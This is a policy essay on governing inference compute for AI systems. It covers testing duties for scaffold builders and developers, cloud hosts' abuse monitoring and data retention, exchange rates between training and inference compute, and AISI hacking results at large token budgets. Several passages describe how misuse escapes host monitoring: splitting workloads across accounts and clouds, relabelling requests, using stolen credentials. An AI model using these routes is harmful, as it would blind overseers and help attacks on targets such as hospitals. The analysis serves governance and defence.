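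Almost anyone may soon be able to build a scaffold without engineering skill, but for now a very good one still takes expertise. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested whether models could write complete scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 and then improve them after feedback, without human edits. Across 27 attempts, the models could do the engineering but didn't reliably make their scaffolds better.

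The natural reply is to regulate only the builders whose systems add substantial capability. Williams and colleagues suggest criteria for identifying builders likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. These builders might have to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. A narrow scope has some precedent, since the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to fall under its rules for modified models.

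A builder may have to test its system to learn whether it needs a full evaluation. As a first check, a developer could give builders a small set of hacking tasks that the model usually fails at the evaluated budget. A builder whose system solved many of them would then need a full evaluation. The tasks would have to test a dangerous ability, because a large gain on puzzles is little evidence of a similar gain in such an ability, as Deep Think's hacking results showed.

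The check also needs a fair baseline. Suppose a builder puts GPT-6 Astra into a new scaffold and scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. That is 37 points higher than with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, but no higher than with OpenAI's own features. If regulators measured uplift from the developer's published score, poor testing by the developer would cause more of its customers to be regulated as builders. Regulators should instead measure uplift from the best result that the developer's own settings and products can produce.

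Public scaffolds make responsibility even harder to assign, because the person who writes one may never meet the person who runs it. The Strands code provides the method, but someone else chooses the model, the target and the budget. It makes sense to place the duty to test first on the organisation that combines these into a product, since it is the first to have the whole system. That would leave a hobbyist who downloads the code and runs it once with no practical duty to test. The model's developer would have to cover that case, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch code repositories and agent benchmarks for powerful new scaffolds.

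### What builders would need from developers

Builders are less able than a model's developers to test their products properly. Williams and colleagues point out that builders may know little about how a model was made, and that those who reach it only through an API may be unable to fix the problems they find. Builders also lack the developers' "helpful-only" versions.

Some of this is easy to fix. Goemans and colleagues want developers to publish detailed model cards and to explain the purpose and limits of their tests. For inference compute, that should mean stating the evaluated budget in tokens and dollars, the number of attempts, the scaffold and the settings. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card falls short because it refers to "high levels of inference" without specifying them. Builders also need to know whether the success curve was still rising at the largest budget tested. If it was, the developer's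 result is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If the curve had levelled off, builders could be somewhat less concerned about using more compute with the same scaffold.

Full publication is risky, because a precise curve for hacking would show an attacker how much to spend. Developers could publish the budgets and share the curves privately with builders whose identity they had checked. They could also run a builder's scaffold on a helpful-only model themselves, without releasing the model. But many builders would hesitate to give their scaffold, which is their main trade secret, to a company that may compete with them, so an independent tester might have to run it instead.

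Even well-informed builders could take blame that belongs to the developer. Williams and colleagues note that developers already publish disclaimers of liability for downstream modifications. In the invented case, the developer could say that it tested 10 million tokens and the firm used a billion. The firm could reply that the developer published a result below the capability threshold without stating the token budget. Both arguments would have some merit, but neither party would have tested the model at a billion tokens.

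A disclosure rule would reduce this problem. A developer that states its evaluated budget and settings could expect builders to test any substantially stronger system they build, while one that states neither would remain responsible for testing at any budget it sells. The rule would give developers a reason to disclose, and it would add a second test instead of letting each side wait for the other to test. Williams and colleagues expect that rules requiring developers to reduce the risks from modifications will be necessary, and would add duties for builders only where builders can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

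Duties on builders work only if the builders are willing to comply. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in autumn 2025 and used it for espionage. This is one of their clearest examples of systems gain. No regulator could have expected the group to evaluate its own product and report the results. The remaining safeguards against such a builder are the developer's tests and controls, and whatever the company running the model can observe.

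## The view that compute hosts should check large inference use

An attacker who wants a very large amount of inference compute has to buy it from someone or own the chips. A few companies dominate the market for renting out chips in large numbers, and they already meter each customer's use for billing. On this view, they should also find out who their heaviest users are, look for signs of misuse and cut off anyone doing something dangerous. They wouldn't have to test what a model can do with a billion tokens.

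Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, made an early and detailed case for involving hosts. They proposed four roles for hosts: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records of compute use, verifying who customers are and what they are doing, and enforcing rules by restricting access. Other industries already do similar work for governments. Banks keep records, verify identities and block illicit transfers, and airlines check passengers and refuse to board some.

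Heim and colleagues wrote mainly about training. A US executive order, since revoked, had told cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider left out services that sell access to a ready-made model, though they thought the same roles could apply to those services. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, explains why these roles are awkward to apply to inference. A company that trains a large model is an identifiable customer with one long job, whereas inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, many written by software.

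### What a host can see

When a cloud company serves a developer's model on its own machines, every prompt and reply passes through those machines. Whoever operates the service can count the tokens, link them to an account and, if the contract allows, read the text. The operator may be the developer rather than the cloud company. Microsoft says that Anthropic runs the inference for Claude models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and is the "data processor", the company that handles customers' data on their behalf. Microsoft provides the login, access controls and billing. For many other companies' models, Microsoft itself is the data processor.

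A host learns much less when a customer rents chips to run their own copy of an open-weight model. Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic technical data would probably let the host distinguish training from inference and estimate the total compute. To learn more, the host would need access to the customer's code and data. Without it, the host might notice several hundred chips running inference all week but not know whether the model was writing advertisements or hacking a power company.

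Amazon lets customers adapt its Nova models and run the adapted models on its SageMaker service, where automated classifiers still check the content and no employee sees it, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. A host can do this when it controls the software that serves the model, but not easily when the customer installs everything.

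Privately owned hardware has no host to monitor its use. Ansari concedes this limit and relies instead on controlling the chips themselves.

### Identity, content and spending

The simplest check is of the customer's identity, which banks call "Know Your Customer". The main AI services already tie each request to an account, but Ansari distinguishes this from the full identity check that financial regulators require. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew a call for the US government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI on their machines and report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a June bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Both proposals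 are mainly about foreign rivals. So is a November export rule that requires a licence for data centres providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An identity check fails if the attacker is using someone else's account, because it leads the host to the account's innocent owner. Anthropic writes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved credentials stolen from business customers.

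Content checks examine what the customer is doing. In Microsoft's description of its procedure for OpenAI's models on Azure, classifiers first label harmful prompts and replies by type and severity. Other software then scores the pattern across the account, and the score rises with frequent severe content or repeated attempts to get around the safeguards. An AI model reviews a sample, and a Microsoft employee may look if the automated review's confidence is too low. If the reviewers confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain before any suspension.

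Hacking is hard to catch with such checks, because an authorised tester and a criminal may send the same request. A single request may also look harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that some serious misuse becomes visible only across many interactions, for example when an attacker divides a task between accounts. Detecting this kind of misuse requires storing traffic.

A host can also look for unusual inference use. Goemans and colleagues think this could work for tasks that attract misuse and benefit greatly from extra inference, such as finding software flaws, but they are unsure whether dangerous use will remain unusual enough to notice. Ansari adds that any fixed threshold becomes less useful over time because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. A host that flags use above a billion tokens this year might miss the same attack next year if it takes only 100 million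 tokens, while flagging more and more ordinary customers.

Goemans and colleagues see combining the checks as the most promising approach. A compute spike together with a warning from a content classifier could justify opening selected logs, though neither would be enough alone.

Checking compute use as well as content can reduce false alarms, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a host has 100,000 business accounts, ten of which are being used to plan attacks. Its content check flags nine of the ten, along with 1% of the innocent accounts, or about 1,000. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts therefore belong to attackers. Now suppose the host inspects a flagged account only if its compute use has also jumped, which is true of eight of the nine attackers' accounts but only 2% of the flagged innocent ones. It then inspects those eight and about 20 innocent accounts, so more than a quarter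 of the accounts it inspects belong to attackers.

The 2% figure is optimistic for security firms. Large authorised tests produce a lot of hacking text and use a lot of compute, so these firms would keep appearing among the 20. Identity checks help because Goemans and colleagues would not open the logs if the use fits a verified customer's legitimate purposes.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's survey covers twenty mechanisms for governing inference: six for monitoring, seven for verifying records and seven for enforcement. Fifteen, including account tracing, token counts, content filters and rate limits, can already build on commercial technology. Two more could be ready in two or three years, and two need perhaps five to ten years of research. Ansari classes the last as speculative. It would measure the energy and cost of each request as a means of oversight.

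A place among the fifteen means only that at least one major provider has the underlying technology in production, perhaps just for billing. A complete safeguard may not exist. Ansari based the ratings on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026. A second rater scored seven of the twenty, chosen at random, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for agreement, was 0.74 with credit for near misses and 0.53 without, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ansari warns against reading much into such a small sample.

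Ansari also rated each mechanism against adversarial developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners, each at low, medium and high capability. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against a user with low capability, six against a user with medium capability and three against a user with high capability. None was adequate against a highly capable deployer such as a state, though three gave partial protection: rate limits, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and secure hardware that can prove what software it is running.

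The result for states follows largely from how Ansari sets up the case. The state runs the model on its own infrastructure, where a host's logs and filters don't exist. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit because the state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but this matters little if it only wants to attack one target. The second rater checked only the readiness ratings, so the ratings against adversaries depend on one person's judgement.

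A state that wants the best closed models still has to get them from someone. The Chinese group that used Claude Code for espionage relied on a company's service, so the company could monitor the group and cut it off. For host checks, the fall from thirteen adequate mechanisms to six probably matters more, since it suggests that many of the mechanisms stop casual misuse but not a competent criminal.

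### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google do now

A suspicious run can be reviewed afterwards only if someone has kept the traffic, meaning the prompts and outputs. Amazon keeps none for older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, according to AWS's *Data retention*. This changed for Anthropic's most capable models when Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon's customers could at first use the model only if they let their traffic go to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS now keeps the traffic itself, has its own staff review it and does not pass it to Anthropic.

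The table gives the default arrangements, drawn from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Microsoft, Google Cloud and InfoQ (2026).

| Model and host | Traffic kept for abuse checks | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models on Amazon | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon | All traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems; AWS staff if flagged |
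| OpenAI's models on Microsoft | Flagged traffic selected for human review | Automated systems; Microsoft staff |
| Claude Fable on Microsoft | All traffic, at least 30 days | Automated systems; Anthropic staff if flagged |
| Google Cloud's standard terms | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | All traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems; Google staff if flagged; Anthropic also receives Fable 5 traffic |

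Anthropic decides how strict hosts must be with its newest models. Its retention rules "follow the model" onto every cloud that offers it, and AWS reviews content only for models whose provider requires human review. Letting developers decide works badly for open-weight models, whose developers have the least control over how people use them. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from the retention that applies to OpenAI's closed models.

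The exceptions are wide. By default, Google exempts customers from standard prompt logging if they have a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract from the standard terms. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off storage and human review. Automated checks may continue, but Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. For a limited time, Anthropic offers eligible customers "zero data retention" on its Fable models, which means nobody stores their prompts and replies after processing. These customers are presumably less likely than most to be criminals, but some can afford enormous inference budgets.

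The contracts place responsibility for use on the customer. AWS holds customers responsible for what they and their end users enter and for the content they generate. It may email them to ask about their use, and may suspend anyone who breaks the rules or doesn't answer. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which covers the Fable models, customers instruct Google to store and review their data.

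None of the three companies lists total inference compute as a reason for review when describing its abuse monitoring. Hosts measure compute use and check content, but nothing they have published connects the two in the way Goemans and colleagues suggest. Quotas would be an easy place to start because, as Ansari points out, a host can change a customer's inference budget by changing a quota, without building anything new. The host could hold an account at a set level until the customer explains what the extra compute is for.

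### Privacy and divided workloads

Reading customers' prompts is more intrusive than counting their tokens. Ansari compares it to surveillance of communications rather than financial reporting, and considers it unsettled whether privacy law permits monitoring detailed enough to be effective. Customers have also objected. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 in June 2026 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids Anthropic's models on Azure because of how they handle data.

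Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026 after work with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a moving window of traffic and send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. This should help a bank catch a thief using its credentials, but it is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker receives the warning. Anthropic restricts the scheme to eligible organisations and, in its interim zero-retention arrangement, still runs its real-time classifiers and enforcement on all traffic.

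OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes a different division of knowledge. An automated system, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August, would send OpenAI the type and severity of a risk but not the underlying text. OpenAI could then act against the account, and the customer could choose to share evidence in its defence. An outsider could therefore stop a malicious customer, but would have to act without seeing what the customer did.

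Privacy rules also make it easier to hide a large job by dividing it. A customer could split a hundred separate attempts among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a supplier of rented chips, and each host would see only part of the total. A single long agent run is harder to disguise because the model stores nothing between requests. Each request has to carry the recent history or a summary of it, so any host that receives one can see roughly what the agent is doing. But if the requests were split among hosts, none would know how many tokens the whole run had used.

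A developer could add up the use of its model across clouds if every host sent it the records. Amazon protected customers' privacy when it stopped passing Fable traffic to Anthropic, but this also made such a count harder. Hosts could share totals, or warnings that leave out the customers' text, but Goemans and colleagues list coordination between cloud companies among the unsolved problems. An agreement between cloud companies would also not cover decentralised networks, which Ansari says split a single request among machines in different places.

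### A billion tokens in ordinary traffic

In the invented case, the security firm's billion tokens might attract no attention. Momentic, a company that tests other firms' software, told Microsoft that it serves "millions of tokens per minute" with Claude on Azure. At two million a minute, it would process a billion in just over eight hours.

Momentic could therefore set off an alarm set at a billion tokens every working day. The host could instead compare each account with its own past use, which might reveal the firm's hundredfold increase. But a company that launches a successful product might show the same increase.

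The firm would be easier to find because a content check would probably flag its hacking text. The host could then look up the account, see that it belonged to a security company, and ask for proof that the target had agreed to the test, or even telephone the target. This is an advantage of involving the host, because no test of the model before release can establish whether a particular hospital consented to a particular attack.

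The host's check may come too late. At the Bedrock rate given earlier, the run lasts 200 minutes. AWS checks its stored traffic offline and emails its questions, so the agent could finish before anyone at the firm read the message. Only an automatic block or pause would be fast enough, but pausing every flagged run would interrupt a lot of legitimate security work.

Stored traffic would still be useful after an incident. If the agent wiped the hospital's records while using Fable 5 on Amazon, investigators could reconstruct what it did from up to 30 days of prompts and replies. If the firm had instead run an open-weight model on rented chips, the host might have little more than billing records.

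The host can't tell when a firm has used more compute on a task than was tested unless the developer publishes the tested amount and the firm labels which requests belong to the same task. With that information, the host could automatically notify the firm when a task reached, for example, ten times the tested amount. This would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to read a prompt. An honest firm could use the notice to decide whether to stop and check its system, but an attacker could avoid the notice by giving every request a different label.

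## The view that the trained model remains the right thing to regulate

Sceptics doubt that extra inference compute can often turn an ordinary model into a dangerous one. They expect the most dangerous systems to run on the most heavily trained models, so they think the main responsibility stays with the few developers who can afford to train them. If they are right, duties for builders and hosts matter less.

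Training-compute thresholds rest on the same reasoning. A regulator counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model and applies extra rules above a set total, such as 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) points out that developers can estimate this total before training starts, but can test capability only once the model exists. A high threshold also exempts most of the industry from the extra rules.

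CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between the two is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen but considers them insufficient alone.

### Ord's challenge

The sceptics are mainly answering Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, separates inference at deployment, which serves a user's request, from inference during training, which a developer uses to produce better training material for another model.

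More inference compute at deployment could let a model below a threshold perform like one above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. An earlier version of Ord's essay, published by Forethought, gives the rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. By that rule, the 10,000-fold increase is equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a similar measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute.

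Ord objects to including inference at deployment in regulators' compute thresholds, because thresholds identify dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of them, and the total would depend on what each customer did with the model. The JRC also leaves this compute out of thresholds aimed at developers, because other people use it downstream.

A developer might use inference during training to make models stronger without anyone outside the company knowing. The developer gives a model extra compute, trains a new model to match the improved results without the extra compute, and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way and could eventually play at about the level of a human professional even without search. Nobody knows whether the method would improve language models as much.

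This second use shifts little responsibility away from developers, since they use the compute and own the result. Ord and the JRC both count inference inside the training process as training compute. Ord worries about timing, because the EU threshold requires oversight only once a company places the model on the market.

Ord doesn't want to abandon thresholds. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, and current methods often stop improving no matter how much compute they use. In the February 2025 version of the essay, Ord wrote of "breaking" the threshold strategy, but in the October version he wrote only that inference scaling would "complicate" it.

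### The exchange rate

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the most direct reply. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though it doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views. The team had proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would be less effective if people could use inference to get around it.

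Ruiloba Portilla collected published results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, on four benchmarks covering graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam and reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the runs by estimated training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on the science questions, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

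Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, so cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute (10^1.4). The two token counts give a factor of only about 14. Both figures fall within the range of 10 to 100 that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2023.

The figure of 25 is also close to what Ord's rule implies. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, raising a model from 10^24 to the level of 10^27 would take about 16,000 times the inference compute, compared with 10,000 in Ord's example. The two disagree much less about this rate than about how far a model can keep improving at it.

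Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. The gains from using more tokens levelled off in every half-year period, although on most of the benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before this happened. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a given amount of training limits how much inference can add.

The evidence for a limit is weaker than the evidence for the price. The curves join the best results of different models, so they don't show how one model's success rate changes with its budget. Scores also have to flatten as they approach 100%. The science test has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens is at most about 8,000 per question, far less than a billion tokens on one target. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are sparse, many of the training figures are estimates, and the analysis leaves out repeated attempts.

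### What a hundredfold shortfall costs

Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, making up for this hundredfold reduction in training would take about 630 times (10^2.8) the inference compute. At the lower rate of 14 times for each tenfold reduction, it would take about 200 times.

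Even 200 may be too high, because Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens, and a token from a smaller model takes less computation. Under the standard recipe that Ord describes, a model with a hundredth of the training compute has about a tenth of the parameters. Each of its tokens needs about a tenth of the computation, so 630 times the tokens would be only about 63 times the compute.

Whether a user can afford 630 times as much inference compute depends mostly on how many tasks they have. A company that answers a million questions a day at one cent each spends $10,000 a day. At 630 times that, it would spend $6.3 million a day and would do better to use a stronger model. An attacker with one target might spend $63,000 instead of $100, still far less than the $10 million Brown thinks a state could spend. A 10-million-token attempt would grow to 6.3 billion tokens, which still fits within the default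 daily quota on Amazon's Bedrock.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. If the stronger model needs an hour and the weaker one has to do 630 times as much work in sequence, the weaker one will take 26 days. Parallel attempts would be faster, but they don't suit every task. The exchange also works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. A factor of 630 is nearly three factors of ten, so it may be close to that limit.

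As prices fall, more of these runs will become affordable. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. That rate would offset a 630-fold increase in cost in about three to four years. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, a factor of 73 a year, would shorten this to 18 months, but the estimates vary widely with the method. Much of the fall comes from better models, so an attacker would have to keep switching to newer ones to benefit from it.

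The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a hundredfold shortfall equals about three years of growth. By the time today's strongest abilities are cheap, the strongest models may be another hundredfold ahead in training compute. This supports the sceptics' claim about who will have the most capable systems, but it doesn't show that everyone else's systems will be harmless.

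### Easy and hard tasks

How far extra inference compute can make up for a weaker model depends on the task. A few more attempts are usually enough on a problem that a weak model solves 20% of the time, but not on one that it solves once in 100,000 attempts. If the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, it may never succeed, and only a better model will help.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested this on mathematics problems by comparing a small model given extra inference compute with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, keeping the total compute for training and inference equal. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the smaller one can use M + 3(M − 1)/R times its normal inference compute, where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in training. For M = 14, that is about 258 times when R = 0.16 but only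 about 16 times when R = 22, because the compute saved in training is spread over more answers.

Extra inference generally helped more than extra training on easy and medium questions, or when R was small, while extra training generally helped more on the hardest questions, or when R was large. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar result in a mathematical model, where extra inference helps more than extra training if the task is easy enough and a good scoring system chooses among the answers.

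Ruiloba Portilla found a related pattern in two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher throughout. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score also rose about five times as much as the smaller model's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test of using tools to serve customers, the smaller model's score rose more.

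A small model with a well-designed search method can beat a much larger one on suitable problems, which seems to contradict the sceptics. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of mathematics problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter model that matched o3-mini, a larger reasoning model, by combining and refining its own answers. The larger models did not use these search methods, so the results don't show which models would do best if all of them did.

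Harder tasks can also gain more from extra inference compute than easy ones. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) gave one model 15 to 20 times its normal compute. Accuracy rose by 9.0 percentage points on hard questions, 8.5 on medium ones and 2.2 on easy ones. The model already got 94.4% of the easy questions right, so it had little room to improve on them. The hard questions were those the model solved less than a quarter of the time, including some it solved occasionally. The study didn't test whether more training would have helped more.

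Hacking probably includes some tasks that suit repeated attempts, such as trying known flaws against many systems, and others that may require a better-trained model, such as attacks that need a new idea. A regulator can't use a single exchange rate between training and inference compute, measured on science questions, to determine which kind of attack a model below the threshold could carry out.

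### DeepSeek-R1

Critics of thresholds often cite DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, and notes that it matched the reported performance of o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a similar figure for R1 and a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, DeepSeek's rise led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold.

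R1 shows that a model below a threshold can come close to the frontier, but it is weak evidence that inference compute made up the difference. R1 and the frontier model it was compared with both reasoned at length before answering, so longer reasoning can't by itself explain how R1 made up for a tenfold gap in training compute. Epoch AI instead discusses more efficient training, including methods copied from leading companies and training on the outputs of stronger models. It doubts that these can fully cover a tenfold gap in every area. The JRC would respond to such progress by continuing to adjust the threshold, which would account for more efficient training but not for a customer using more inference compute.

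### Pushing a strong model further

The sceptics mainly argue about which models are dangerous, and much less about who should be accountable when a customer gives an already strong model more compute. Suppose the developer in the invented case trained its model with 10^26 FLOP. The model is above the EU threshold whether the security firm uses 10 million tokens or a billion, so regulators can use the threshold to identify a developer to regulate, but not to decide what inference budget the developer should test.

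The exchange rate is also a reason not to ignore the larger budget. If 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute are equivalent to one order of magnitude more training compute, a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to about 27 times the training compute. The firm would be using something like a model trained with 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly two years ahead at the recent rate of growth. A sensible regulator would not let a developer release such a model based only on tests of its predecessor. The comparison fails if the model's performance plateaus first, but the developer would have to test larger budgets to find out.

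The view therefore fits well with a duty on developers to test at large budgets. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call and run dangerous-capability tests at the maximum budget used in deployment. A per-call figure would not capture the security firm's total use, because the firm could reach a billion tokens through thousands of ordinary calls.

Goemans and colleagues raise the sceptics' objection to their own proposals and accept that many of the best-known gains from scaffolds, including Google's Big Sleep, came from models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available abilities improve, more people can do serious harm, even if the leading developers still have the strongest systems. For example, a hospital with outdated software is at risk from any model good enough to break in, even if better models exist.

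This reply is strongest for open-weight models. The developer of a weaker open model can't cut off an attacker who spends 630 times as much on one target, and rules for frontier developers don't apply to that attacker. The expense limits the danger, since few people could repeat such an attack against thousands of targets. A regulator could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP to cover models that attackers might use this way, but the rules would then apply to many smaller developers, including some whose models nobody would spend that much to misuse.

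## How much capability larger inference budgets add

Most recent models keep getting better at hacking as their inference budget grows, up to the 50 or 100 million tokens per attempt at which testers usually stop. On medical questions, models stop improving within their first 16,000 tokens. A developer that tested with a hundredth of the compute its customers use may therefore have missed a great deal of capability or almost none, depending on the task.

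### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared twelve models on seven benchmarks. They ran six of the models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the five benchmarks that don't involve hacking. These were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria) and Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions, which a model could solve by guessing repeatedly. For hacking, the researchers reused AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 short tasks and five models on one long simulated attack.

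On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on its answers and five without. Attempts with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. The others continued until the tokens ran out or another model judged at least three consecutive answers equivalent.

To draw a success curve, the researchers noted how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. The attempt counts as zero before that point and keeps its best score afterwards. The curve is the average over all N attempts:

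S(t) = (1/N) × Σ s_i × 1(κ_i ≤ t)

Here t is the number of tokens used, s_i is the best score of attempt i (1 or 0 on most benchmarks), and κ_i is the token count at which the attempt first reached that score. The last term is 0 until t reaches κ_i and 1 from then on. The curve never falls, because an attempt keeps its best score even if the model finds the right answer and then abandons it.

The table shows the average gain, in points out of 100, when the budget rises from the top of the usual published range to the researchers' cap. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

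| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

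The gain on TerminalBench looks negligible because the cap was only 1.4 times the usual budget. Models were still improving there nearly as fast per tenfold increase in budget as on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, scores hardly moved even though the cap was 625 times the usual budget. Models also differed widely on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, with a spread of 10 or 11 points around each average.

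AISI's blog post *More compute, more capability*, based on the same research as the table, gives a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This seems to contradict the table because the two cover different token ranges. The blog post's figure covers 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the table starts at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, so the SWE-Bench Pro ranges don't overlap. Models made most of their progress on these tasks at token budgets below those in the table.

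For TerminalBench, the blog post's starting point of 7.3 million tokens is probably already more than an ordinary test allows on most tasks. Models used roughly that many tokens in 3.3 hours, the longest time limit for any task. The median limit is 15 minutes, so a standard test stops most tasks much earlier.

Readers often can't tell how many tokens a test allowed. McFadyen and colleagues looked through 61 papers, system cards, leaderboards and company announcements that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 of the 61 gave no token limit.

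### Hacking tasks and simulated attacks

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, published results from running models on their private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A developer that stopped testing at 10 million would have recorded all of those tasks as beyond its model. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget.

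With a cap of 50 million tokens, these attempts cost AISI about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At $10 each, running all 71 short tasks five times costs about $3,550 per model, a tenth of the total at Brown's $100 per attempt. AISI's most expensive attempts cost roughly $1 per million tokens, so even the billion tokens in the invented case might cost only about $1,000.

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed, and it falls as the budget grows. It eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. A tester can use the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid wasting money, and an attacker can use it to decide when to abandon an attempt and start another.

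The short tasks mostly test one skill at a time. For AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) built two simulated networks where an attack requires a chain of skills. The Last Ones is a company network where the attacker has to complete 32 steps, including scouting the network, stealing credentials and moving between machines, to reach a protected database. Cooling Tower is an industrial control system where the attack takes seven steps.

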